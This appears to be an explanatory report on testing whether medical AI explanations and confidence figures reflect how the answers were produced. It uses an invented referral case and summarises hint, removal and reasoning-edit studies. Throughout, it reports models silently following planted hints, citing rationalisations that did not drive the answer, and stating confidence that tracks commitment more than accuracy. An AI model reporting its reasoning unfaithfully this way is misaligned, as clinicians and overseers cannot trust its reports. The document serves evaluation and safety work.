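# Checking whether a medical AI's stated reasoning and confidence match what it does

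## What a medical AI says about its own answers

Hospitals use artificial intelligence to suggest diagnoses, read scans, draft notes and flag patients who may be getting worse. Many of these systems display reasons alongside their answers, such as a list of findings, a paragraph of argument or a coloured patch on an X-ray, and sometimes a level of confidence. Clinicians use the reasons and confidence levels to decide how much to rely on an answer, but these can be wrong even when the answer is right. The reasons may have had no part in producing the answer, or may mention findings that nobody recorded, and a system that displays 90% confidence may be right far less often than that.

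Most older medical AI tools do one job, such as estimating a patient's risk of developing sepsis from vital signs and blood tests. Many newer tools use large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate new text. These tools explain their answers in fluent clinical prose that reads much like a colleague's reasoning but is produced in a very different way.

### An invented case

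In a hypothetical case, a 64-year-old arrives at an emergency department short of breath, with a referral note from a family doctor that ends "?PE", shorthand for a suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung). The department's software sends the note, the nurse's observations and the blood results to a commercial language model, with standing instructions to return a diagnosis, the findings that support it and a percentage confidence. The model gives pulmonary embolism as the likely diagnosis and lists two supporting findings, leg swelling and a raised level of D-dimer (a fragment of dissolving clot that also rises in infection and after surgery). It reports 90% confidence and does not include the referral note among its reasons.

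Every part of that display might be correct. A swollen leg can point to a clot that started there, and doctors order a D-dimer when they suspect one. But the display would look the same if the model had copied the family doctor's guess and then added the findings that usually go with it.

### How the answer and its reasons come about

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the text so far (here the instructions, the referral note and the results) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. A few repetitions produce "pulmonary embolism", and the next few produce the mention of the leg swelling and the D-dimer by the same procedure.

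The model learns the rules that turn the input into those probabilities during training; developers do not write them. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, these rules are encoded in the billions of computations behind each word, and the company's own engineers cannot simply read them. So when the model goes on to give a reason for its diagnosis, it produces text that fits what came before, and nothing in the procedure ensures that this text describes the computation that produced the diagnosis.

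Anthropic's researchers found that a model's account of its reasoning can differ from the computation it performed, even in a simple sum. They traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the result, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic says this is probably because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. A medical AI could similarly learn from doctors' justifications in textbooks and case reports to cite leg swelling and D-dimer when explaining a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, whether or not it used those findings to reach the diagnosis, though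 the experiment did not test this.

The same work also found an accurate explanation. On a problem that called for the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched an internal step that represented the square root of 64. A model's explanations can therefore be accurate on one question and not on another, and the wording gives little help in telling which. A hospital could not find out by tracing the model's computation either, because the method captured only a fraction of it even on short prompts and took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of tens of words.

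Many current models generate reasoning before the answer as well as after it. The reasoning before the answer is called the chain of thought. The model produces it in the same way as the rest of its text, although it sounds like a look at the machine at work. The blog post *What is reasoning* illustrates this with an open model from OpenAI, which marks the start and end of its reasoning with marker tokens. Separate software then routes the text between them into its own stream. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, likewise describes the reasoning as "still generated content".

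When the reasoning comes first, it can shape the answer, because each token depends on the text before it. This is why it helps with hard problems. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response. It remains uncertain whether the reasoning shaped a particular answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that a chain of thought tends to be faithful where the model needs it to get the task right, but that a model can also keep generating reasoning long after its answer has become fixed. A model may well need no written reasoning to diagnose a textbook pulmonary embolism when the referral note already names the suspected diagnosis.

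### Where "90%" comes from

A confidence figure that a medical AI writes in its answer, such as "90%", is easy to confuse with the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. The written figure is itself a few tokens of text. If the model gives the token "90" a probability of 0.6, that is the chance that "90" comes next in the text. It doesn't directly measure how likely the patient is to have a lung disease.

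A model's stated confidence seems to draw on an evaluation of its answer that it forms without being asked. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Google DeepMind, mainly using the open model Gemma 3 27B and general-knowledge questions. The researchers altered the model's internal activity at single positions in the text and checked whether the stated confidence changed. It changed when they intervened just after the answer, before the model had processed any request for a confidence rating. The evaluation also seems to include information that the token probabilities don't capture. Six measures built from those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal state just after the answer explained 38%.

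In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its own answer again and had to choose between passing it to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. How well confidence predicts correctness can be measured by how often a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 expected from guessing. Across four models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.68 on this measure, while adjusted token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80.

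Hospitals can rarely use the better signal because, as Kumaran and colleagues note, most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities. Two smaller results also suggest that a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small open model encodes its stated confidence and its actual accuracy almost independently of each other. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), forecasts that a model stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time. None of these experiments involved patients or focused on clinical questions, so they explain how a stated confidence such as 90% can differ from actual accuracy but do not show how large the difference is in an emergency department. Finding that out requires measuring calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of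 answers that prove correct.

### What a hospital gets to see

Hospital staff may meet four quite different things under the name of an explanation.

The raw chain of thought is the full reasoning text as the model generated it. Hospitals that reach a model through its vendor's interface normally do not receive it. Anthropic's interface has no setting that returns it, and OpenAI's hosted models do not expose it either, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did return its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models switched to a summary, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. A hospital can still get the full text if it runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. The OpenAI page describes how to return it from the company's open models.

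Vendors supply a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text. Anthropic has a different model write the summary, and for current Claude models the interface includes it only if a developer asks. OpenAI also includes a summary only on request. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but they could still omit a passing line such as "the referral already suspects PE".

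A model may also generate an explanation after the answer, because a clinician has typed "why?" or because the software routinely prompts for reasons. The leg swelling and the D-dimer in the invented case come from this kind of explanation. It may not draw on the chain of thought. In OpenAI's example of a multi-turn conversation, the question and answer carry over to the next turn without the reasoning tokens. Models may also predict their own behaviour poorly. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites work by Zeng and colleagues in which models often mispredicted how a change to the prompt would alter their output. A reply that the diagnosis would have been the same without the referral note is a prediction of this kind.

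Older prediction and imaging tools use feature lists and heat maps to explain their results. A sepsis score may come with a list of the five measurements that contributed most to it, and a chest X-ray classifier may come with a coloured overlay on the region that counted most. A second calculation, run on the model or on its inputs and outputs, produces these explanations by estimating how much each measurement or patch of the image moved the result. They are more closely tied to the model's computation than a paragraph of generated text, but they are still estimates, and a heat map that highlights the base of the right lung does not show what about that region mattered.

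A tool built on a vendor's language model usually provides an answer, an explanation generated after the answer, and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. The vendors' guides describe what a software developer can obtain, but the company that sells the finished product to the hospital may pass on less. The hospital can't see the model's parameters or its internal activity while it processes a case. The hospital can change the inputs and compare the outputs, and it can check the outputs against the patient's record and against what later turned out to be wrong with the patient.

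### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person who reads it. It is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. A physician can judge plausibility from the screen. Faithfulness depends on something that is not on the screen, and it comes in degrees: Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, take over a definition by Jacovi and Goldberg, for whom it is the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the process behind the output. (The exact conditions are a matter of some dispute.)

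An explanation can be plausible without reflecting what led the AI to its answer, and the reverse is also possible. Leg swelling and a raised D-dimer make a plausible case for pulmonary embolism (PE) whether or not they influenced the answer. If the stated reason had instead been that the referring doctor suspected PE, few clinicians would have been impressed, but it might have been the more faithful explanation.

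Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, warn that a medical AI's chain of thought can justify a recommendation while leaving out the spurious correlation behind it. Of the 35 medical papers in their sample, 14 rested a central claim on the assumption that the chain of thought shows how the model actually reasons. This proportion is rough, because the sample is small and a language model classified the papers from excerpts. Barez and colleagues recommend using the chain of thought for communication and monitoring, but object to treating it as sufficient evidence of how the model works.

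### Why accuracy does not settle it

The display in the invented case raises several separate questions. Was the answer based on the leg swelling and the D-dimer, or on "?PE"? Are those findings in the record? The nurse may have written that both legs looked normal, or nobody may have examined them. Do about nine in ten patients given the 90% figure turn out to have the diagnosis? And did the system state something that its own information contradicts, for instance that it had set the referral note aside when its chain of thought used it? That would be a different kind of problem from misreading a blood result.

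Vendors and researchers most often quote accuracy, the share of answers that match a reference diagnosis. If the referring doctors' guesses are right for 80 of every 100 patients, a tool that merely repeats the guess will score 80%. So will a tool that ignores the guess, weighs the findings and gets 80 patients right. The difference shows only when a referral has a wrong guess or none. Either tool could also display "90%" confidence for every patient, or "80%" for every patient, without changing its accuracy. Because the score only compares the answer with the reference diagnosis, it can't detect a conflict between what the tool stated and the information it had. A tool that invents a swelling in the leg loses no points if it correctly diagnoses a clot.

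Jiang and colleagues point out that an answer can be correct and complete even though the reasons given for it played no part in producing it. They also advise caution about accuracy figures, which often come from exam questions. They cite a study by Alaa and colleagues in which a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real clinical cases, and the ranking of models could reverse between the two. Jiang and colleagues also reviewed the instruments that could score clinical reasoning directly and found that faithfulness was the aspect these covered least. Only one clinical study in their review had tested whether the written steps caused the answer, and it used multiple-choice questions.

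## Whether the stated reasons drive the answer

To find out whether the leg swelling and the D-dimer affected the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, an evaluator has to change the input or the reasoning text, rerun the case and see whether the answer changes. What to change depends on how the evaluator defines a faithful explanation.

### Four conditions

Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) general definition of faithfulness gives testers little guidance. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that Jacovi and Goldberg themselves thought several definitions could be valid, depending on how one measures faithfulness.

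Barez and colleagues use a more exact definition, in which an explanation is faithful if it is a correct but simplified account of cause and effect inside the computation. It must identify the factors that mattered and describe how they combined to give the answer, but it can leave out most of the arithmetic. They split this definition into four conditions.

Causal relevance means that each stated step affects the answer. Suppose the model writes "the left leg is swollen" and then diagnoses pulmonary embolism. If a tester changes this step to "the left leg is not swollen" and the diagnosis stays the same, the step was causally irrelevant.

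Causal dependence means that the model reached its conclusion because of its stated reasoning. If "?PE" in the referral note determined the answer, the findings the model lists may all be true, but the diagnosis does not depend on them.

An explanation is complete if it includes every factor that was critical to the answer. If the model used both the D-dimer and the family doctor's guess, an explanation that mentions only the D-dimer is accurate but incomplete. A physician who relied on it could not predict how the model would answer when the next referral contains a wrong guess.

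Soundness means that the reasoning is good by the standards of the field. "The D-dimer is raised, so there is a clot" is unsound, because a raised D-dimer can have other causes. This condition fits awkwardly with the others, since a model might reach its diagnosis by that bad inference and report it accurately. For this reason, Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, yet they then call the four conditions jointly necessary. A hospital would probably do better to assess soundness separately, because a physician can judge it by reading the explanation, while the other three conditions require an experiment.

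Many researchers skip the experiment. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, with "chain of thought" or a similar term in the abstract. They had the language model GPT-4o sort the papers by how much their claims depend on the chain of thought being faithful. In 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument would fail if the chain of thought did not reflect the model's computation. Among the medical papers mentioned earlier, the share is almost twice as high, at 14 of 35 (40%). The overall figure may well be too high. A random sample of 100 papers should contain about 22 that GPT-4o counted as dependent, and when the researchers classified such a sample by hand, they rejected 10 of those.

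### Adding a cue

The cue test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that the models often chose that letter on the next question, that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the explanations never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote an answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

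A hospital could run the same kind of test on the "?PE" in a referral note. It would need archived cases in which the final diagnosis was not PE, because adding "?PE" reveals nothing if the model would diagnose PE anyway, as it might well do from the blood results alone in the invented case. For each case, the tester would proceed as follows.

1. Remove any suspected diagnosis from the referral note, send the case to the model and record the diagnosis and the explanation.
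2. Add "?PE" to the end of the note, change nothing else, and send the case to the same model version again.
3. Count the cue as influential only if the diagnosis has changed to PE.
4. In those cases, check whether the explanation mentions the referring doctor's suspicion.
5. Send the version without the cue a second time, because a model can change its answer between identical runs.

Suppose the hospital has 200 such cases and, without the cue, the model gives a diagnosis other than PE in 180 of them. When "?PE" is added, 45 of those 180 diagnoses change to PE, and 9 of the 45 explanations mention the referral. The cue's influence rate is 45 out of 180, or 25%, and the acknowledgement rate is 9 out of 45, or 20%. If 6 of the 180 also change to PE in the second run without the cue, chance variation could account for about 6 of the 45 changes, and the cue's own effect is closer to 39 out of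 180, or 22%.

The 36 silent changes are the most worrying because in each one a clinician would see a diagnosis of PE and a list of findings, with no sign that a colleague's guess had changed the answer. The 135 cases that did not switch provide little evidence about the explanations, since an accurate explanation need not mention a cue the model ignored.

### How medical models responded to hints

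In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial models that now have successors. They used 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one experiment, they added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning and an answer.

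Accuracy rose to 99% or 100% when the hint was right. When it was wrong, ChatGPT chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Accuracy fell from 91% to 26% for ChatGPT, from 89% to 20% for Claude and from 87% to 13% for Gemini. The researchers then searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint". Claude's explanations acknowledged the wrong hint in 51 of 100 runs. The researchers found no acknowledgements in ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanations, although the search could have missed subtle ones.

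These counts cover every run with a wrong hint, including those in which the model resisted it. Excluding the runs in which it resisted makes little difference for Claude, whose explanations acknowledged the hint in about 41 of the 80 runs in which it followed the hint. Claude chose the hinted option about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint.

Claude's explanations never acknowledged a correct hint. Young cites a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A hospital that tests only with wrong hints could therefore overestimate how often the explanations acknowledge hints in everyday use, when the referring doctor is usually right.

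The hint in this experiment was blunt, and Afolabi and colleagues accept that compliance may be unsurprising in models trained to follow instructions. A family doctor's guess, written as a question mark and two letters at the end of a referral note, puts less pressure on the answer, so the rates of 74% to 85% are not estimates of how often a model would follow such a guess.

Another of their experiments repeated Turpin's set-up, with three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B. When the correct answer was a different option, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, and their accuracy was slightly higher than without the pattern. No explanation mentioned the position of the answers, but the pattern had hardly influenced the models' choices. Newer models may have become more robust to this cue, or the questions may have been too easy for it to matter, and the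 experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Ji, Guo and colleagues, in *MedOmni-45°*, ran a much larger medical cue test, with 1,804 multiple-choice questions and seven models. They wrote seven kinds of hint:

- an appeal to clinical guidelines
- a suggestion from the user
- highlighting on one of the options
- information from a doubtful source
- an answer implied by structured data around the question
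- a preference built into the scoring instructions
- a reminder of the model's own earlier answer

Each hint came in two versions that favoured different options, so each model answered every question 15 times, including once without a hint. A judge model decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

Their formula for faithfulness is the share of all runs in which the model switched to the hinted option and acknowledged the hint. A model that switches in 20% of runs and acknowledges the hint whenever it does would score only 20%. However, the results they plot are the share of switched answers in which the model acknowledged the hint, which is the acknowledgement rate as used here.

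The rate reached as high as 84% for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, but stayed between 20% and 30% for GPT-4o, which was better at resisting the hints. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medicine, had nearly the highest accuracy but did unexpectedly poorly on a combined score for acknowledging and resisting hints.

The acknowledgement rate also varied with the kind of hint, averaging below 10% for both the structured data and the reminder of an earlier answer. The reminder rarely changed an answer, so its rate is presumably based on few cases. Hints that appealed to guidelines did the least harm to the openness of the reasoning and to the answers.

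### The wording and place of the cue

Young ran the paired procedure on 12 open-weight models, using 498 general-knowledge and science questions and six kinds of cue. The cue changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7% of those. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the number of parameters explained almost none of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, against the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement explain the gap, so the higher figure is weak evidence of progress. (How to score an acknowledgement is itself in dispute.)

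Models acknowledged some cues far more often than others. The rate was 79.4% when the cue was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer. Ji and colleagues also found a low rate for reminders of an earlier answer. That cue can easily arise in a hospital when a clinician asks a follow-up question in the same conversation. Of these cues, the professor's opinion is the most similar to a family doctor's suspected diagnosis.

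Young also used a cruder keyword search to compare the chain of thought with the final answer text. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the cue, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. These numbers are rough because a keyword can appear when the model merely restates the question. The difference still matters for hospitals, which often receive only the final text. It also limits what Afolabi and colleagues' experiment can show about ChatGPT and Gemini, because they examined a short explanation written for the user, and any hidden reasoning might have mentioned the hint.

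How a cue reaches the model also matters. In many products, software fetches the patient's documents and passes them to the model as a tool result, separately from what the clinician typed. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) placed identical text in either the user's message or a tool result. Their cues concerned the user's preferences, such as political views, not diagnoses. Some cues stated the preference in a summary, while in others the model had to infer it from raw emails, notes or browsing history.

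A stricter standard required the chain of thought to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, rather than only mention the cue. All 15 open-weight models met this standard less often when the cue came through a tool result, and also less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between the two routes ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. The model with the largest difference seldom followed cues from tool results, so it made few changes without disclosing them.

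Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, but this did not reliably help. They measured how often each model followed a cue without saying so, and compared the rate for cues in the user's message with the rate for cues that arrived by the other route. With the instruction, the difference narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models silently followed cues in the user's message more often. A hospital that wants to know how a model treats referral letters should therefore put its test cue in a letter and send it the usual way, because a cue typed into the chat window could give a more favourable result.

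### Removing the cited evidence

A high acknowledgement rate shows only that the model tends to disclose the cue the tester planted. As Barez and colleagues point out, the other steps in the explanation may still have had no effect on the answer. The removal test checks those steps.

In their removal experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They replaced one quoted passage with the word "REDACTED", asked the question again, then restored the passage before redacting the next. One question described a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. A model that quoted all three findings would answer the question three more times, each time with a different finding redacted.

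The main measure is causal density. If question *i* has *T*ᵢ quoted passages, and removing *c*ᵢ of them one at a time changes the answer, then over *N* questions

causal density = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c*ᵢ / *T*ᵢ).

If removing one of the three findings changed the answer about the baby, that question would contribute one third to the average. The damage rate is a similar average over the questions the model first answered correctly, counting only removals that led to a wrong answer. The rescue rate is the average over the questions it first got wrong, counting only removals that led to the right answer.

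| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the full question | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Average accuracy after a removal | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Causal density | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Damage rate | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Rescue rate | 31% | 14% | 22% |

Removing a passage the model had cited as a reason changed its answer only about one time in ten. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the cited reasons were rationalisations. They also conclude that removals helped more often than they harmed, because the damage rate was lower than the rescue rate for all three models.

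That conclusion does not follow, because the two rates cover very different numbers of questions. ChatGPT got only 8 of the 100 questions wrong at the start, so its rescue rate of 31% is an average over eight questions. Across all 100, removals cost it about 4.6 percentage points of accuracy and gained it about 2.5. The other two models also lost more than they gained, which is why accuracy fell for all three. (The paper's text gives Claude's fall as one point, but its damage and rescue rates fit the eight points in the table.)

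The one-in-ten result is more reliable, but it doesn't show that the other nine in ten cited reasons had no effect on the answer. The question about the baby mentions his bacterial infections twice, so the model still had one mention after the researchers redacted the other. Even without such repetition, several findings can point to the same diagnosis, and removing one leaves the rest to support it. Afolabi and colleagues call their result a lower bound for this reason.

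In the invented case, a tester could delete the D-dimer result and run the case again. If the answer is still PE, the leg swelling may have been enough to produce it, so the next step is to delete both findings. If the answer is still PE without them and changes only when "?PE" is also deleted, it probably depended mostly on the referral note.

Blanking out text also makes the record look strange. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) change the content instead. A second language model rewrites the question to change one concept, such as turning a swollen leg into a normal one, while keeping the text natural. The researchers estimate how much each concept affects the answer, using a statistical model that pools information across questions, and compare these effects with the concepts the explanation presents as influential. The method covers both relevance and completeness, because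 an explanation can fail by citing a finding that had little effect or by omitting one that had a large effect. On medical questions, they found explanations that were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

### Altering the reasoning text

In the remaining tests, researchers edit the chain of thought and leave the patient's record unchanged. Lanham and colleagues (2023) introduced several of these tests, using Claude models.

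One test is to cut the reasoning short. The tester makes the model answer with no chain of thought, then with only the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on, and records how often each answer matches the one the model gave after the full text. If the model answers pulmonary embolism before any reasoning and keeps that answer as sentences are added, the text probably did not decide the answer. If the answer settles only after the sentence about the D-dimer, that sentence probably mattered.

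A tester can also insert a mistake into the model's written reasoning, such as changing "the D-dimer is raised" to "the D-dimer is normal", and have the model continue from there. A model that relies on that reasoning should often reach a different diagnosis, or at least correct the error openly. If it still diagnoses pulmonary embolism without correcting the error, the original sentence was not supporting the conclusion.

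The last variant replaces the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots. Generating more tokens gives a model more computation before it answers, which might help whatever the tokens contain. If the model does as well with dots as with sentences, the benefit did not come from the content of the sentences. Barez and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which models using filler solved problems they had failed to solve without it, particularly after training designed for this.

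Lanham and colleagues found that the influence of the reasoning text on the answer varied widely between tasks. In one example from this work, cited by Barez and colleagues, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after the researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". Barez and colleagues also cite the work as evidence that explanations became less faithful as models grew larger. The models tested are now old, and Barez and colleagues describe the later evidence on size as mixed. A model that can recall an answer has little need of the written steps, so results from easy exam questions may not apply to difficult patients. It is also unclear how much edited reasoning can prove, because the model might never have produced that text itself.

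Some faults in a chain of thought can be found by reading it, without editing it. Arcuschin and colleagues found chains that contained an error and later continued with the correct value without noting the change. A clinical version might misstate the patient's oxygen saturation in one line and use the true figure in the next. Following the written steps would give a different result, so the model must have got the correct value some other way.

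To edit the reasoning, a tester has to be able to alter the chain of thought and let the model continue from it. A hospital can do this with an open-weight model, but with a vendor's hosted model it can normally run only cue tests and removal tests.

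## What the faithfulness tests prove and do not prove

In the hospital's invented cue test, 36 diagnoses changed to pulmonary embolism (PE) after a tester added "?PE" to the referral note, and the explanations did not mention the referral. An evaluator who calls those 36 explanations unfaithful relies on three premises:

1. The cue changed the answer.
2. The explanation does not mention the cue.
3. A faithful explanation would have mentioned it.

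The repeat run without the cue tests the first premise for the group as a whole, but it cannot show which of the 36 changes were due to chance. Researchers disagree about the other two premises, and this affects how a hospital should interpret an acknowledgement rate.

### Whether a faithful explanation has to mention the cue

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that an explanation that omits the cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a language model performs a huge number of computations at once and a paragraph of text can describe only some of them. Similarly, a physician's note that gives the two strongest reasons for a diagnosis is not made false by leaving out a third. The paper does not claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

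The study first reproduced the usual result. Three small open models answered science and common-sense questions that came with one of three hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in metadata, or black squares that marked an option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought did not mention the hint in roughly 80% or more of cases.

The researchers also tested whether these silent chains of thought affected the answer. When they replaced the whole text with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in about 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares on one set of questions. They also trained the models to forget single reasoning steps. In Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that mattered to the answer. The share was much lower for Gemma 3 4B, where none of the 83 chains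 on one set of questions with the professor hint contained such a step. These tests are evidence that some silent chains affected the answer, but they reveal little about what the chains left out.

Their main evidence for incompleteness comes from repeated sampling. If a model omits the hint only because its explanation is short, another run of the same question might include it. They ran each question 128 times and calculated a score called faithful@k, the chance that at least one of *k* explanations mentions the hint. If *n* runs switched to the hinted answer and *c* of them mention the hint, the score for that question is

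faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose a model switches to PE in 10 runs of one case and mentions the referral in 2 of them. A single explanation picked at random has a 20% chance of mentioning it. For four explanations the chance is 1 − 70/210, or 67%.

With the professor hint, Gemma scored close to 0.9 at 16 explanations, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. The small models' scores barely changed with the metadata and black-square hints. Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with all three hints, but most with the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava interpret a steep rise as a sign of incompleteness and a flat line as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

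The steep rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score rises with more runs for any model that occasionally mentions the hint. In single runs, Gemma mentioned the professor in about 18% of its switched answers. If every run had that chance, 16 runs would contain at least one mention 96% of the time. For the metadata hint, the single-run rate was about 0.5%, so the chance of at least one mention in 16 runs would be only 8%. Real questions differ from one another, so this arithmetic is rough, but it shows that different starting rates alone can produce one steep curve and one nearly flat one. Zaman and Srivastava reject the possibility that the model is only occasionally faithful, partly because they would then expect similar growth for every hint, but there is little reason to expect similar growth when the starting rates are this far apart.

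A clinician also normally reads one explanation, not sixteen.

### Influence that passes through the text

A chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint might still carry the hint's influence to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested this with causal mediation analysis, which splits the hint's effect into a part that passes through the written reasoning and a part that bypasses it.

In the invented case, a tester would need the referral note with and without "?PE", and the reasoning the model wrote for each version. The tester first combines the note containing "?PE" with the reasoning written without it. If PE becomes more probable, the cue must have acted directly. The tester then combines the clean note with the reasoning written under the influence of "?PE". If PE becomes more probable now, the influence came through the text. With *x* for the clean note, *x*ₕ for the note with the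 cue, *c* and *c*ₕ for the two chains of thought, and *p* for the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are averages over many cases:

direct effect = average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

If the model gives PE a probability of 10% with the clean note and the reasoning that goes with it, 25% after the first swap and 45% after the second, the direct effect is 15 percentage points (25 − 10) and the indirect effect is 35 (45 − 10).

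With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect, even though the chains of thought never mentioned the professor. The metadata hint affected answers mostly directly, while the black squares did so mostly through the chain of thought. So for at least some hints, the reasoning influences the answer and isn't just added after the model has settled on one.

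Even when a hint affects the answer through the stated reasoning, that reasoning can mislead. Some of the hinted chains that Zaman and Srivastava print contain false statements, and one stretches the phrase "electrical path" to mean a physical path that must stay clear. A medical model might similarly read "?PE" in a referral, write that the left leg is swollen when the nurse did not record any swelling, and then diagnose PE because of the swelling. The claim of swelling would have led to the diagnosis, but a physician would not learn that the referral had prompted the claim.

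*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The reasoning must contain the information that matters, the answer must depend on the reasoning, and the prompt must affect the answer only through the reasoning. An indirect effect above zero is evidence only that the answer depends on the reasoning.

### Why the omission still matters to a clinician

Part of this dispute is about the word "faithful". Barez and colleagues make completeness a condition of faithfulness, so an explanation that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful by definition. Zaman and Srivastava treat completeness as a separate matter. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought that leaves out a memorised shortcut "lossy, not false", but they class the omission of a hint that changed the answer as actively misleading. They reply to Zaman and Srivastava in one sentence, granting that hint tests can overstate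 unfaithfulness but adding that any notable amount of it is still dangerous.

That reply is weak, but the clinical setting offers a better one. The emergency physician has probably read the family doctor's note. If the model then diagnoses PE and cites only the leg swelling and the D-dimer, the physician may think two independent opinions favour PE when the model has only copied the family doctor's. The physician makes the same mistake whether we call the explanation unfaithful or merely incomplete. A low acknowledgement rate is therefore a good reason not to use the tool as a second opinion on referred patients, even though it does not prove that the cited findings had no effect on the diagnosis.

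This use fits Zaman and Srivastava's description of the cue test. They think it measures whether a model reports a known influence, and that this is worth knowing.

### What counts as a mention

The share of explanations found to mention the cue depends on how they are scored. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) took the 10,276 changed answers from the cue tests on 12 open-weight models and scored the same chains of thought in three ways. A keyword search with 38 patterns found an acknowledgement of the cue in 74.4% of them. When three judge models voted on the chains that the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. The 69.7% mentioned earlier came from a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the cue served as a reason for the answer.

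The gap depended heavily on the kind of hint. In the table, kappa measures how well the keyword search with three judges agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.

| Hint | Keyword search | Keyword search and three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| An answer in the metadata | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
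| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Information about the grader | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two methods would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

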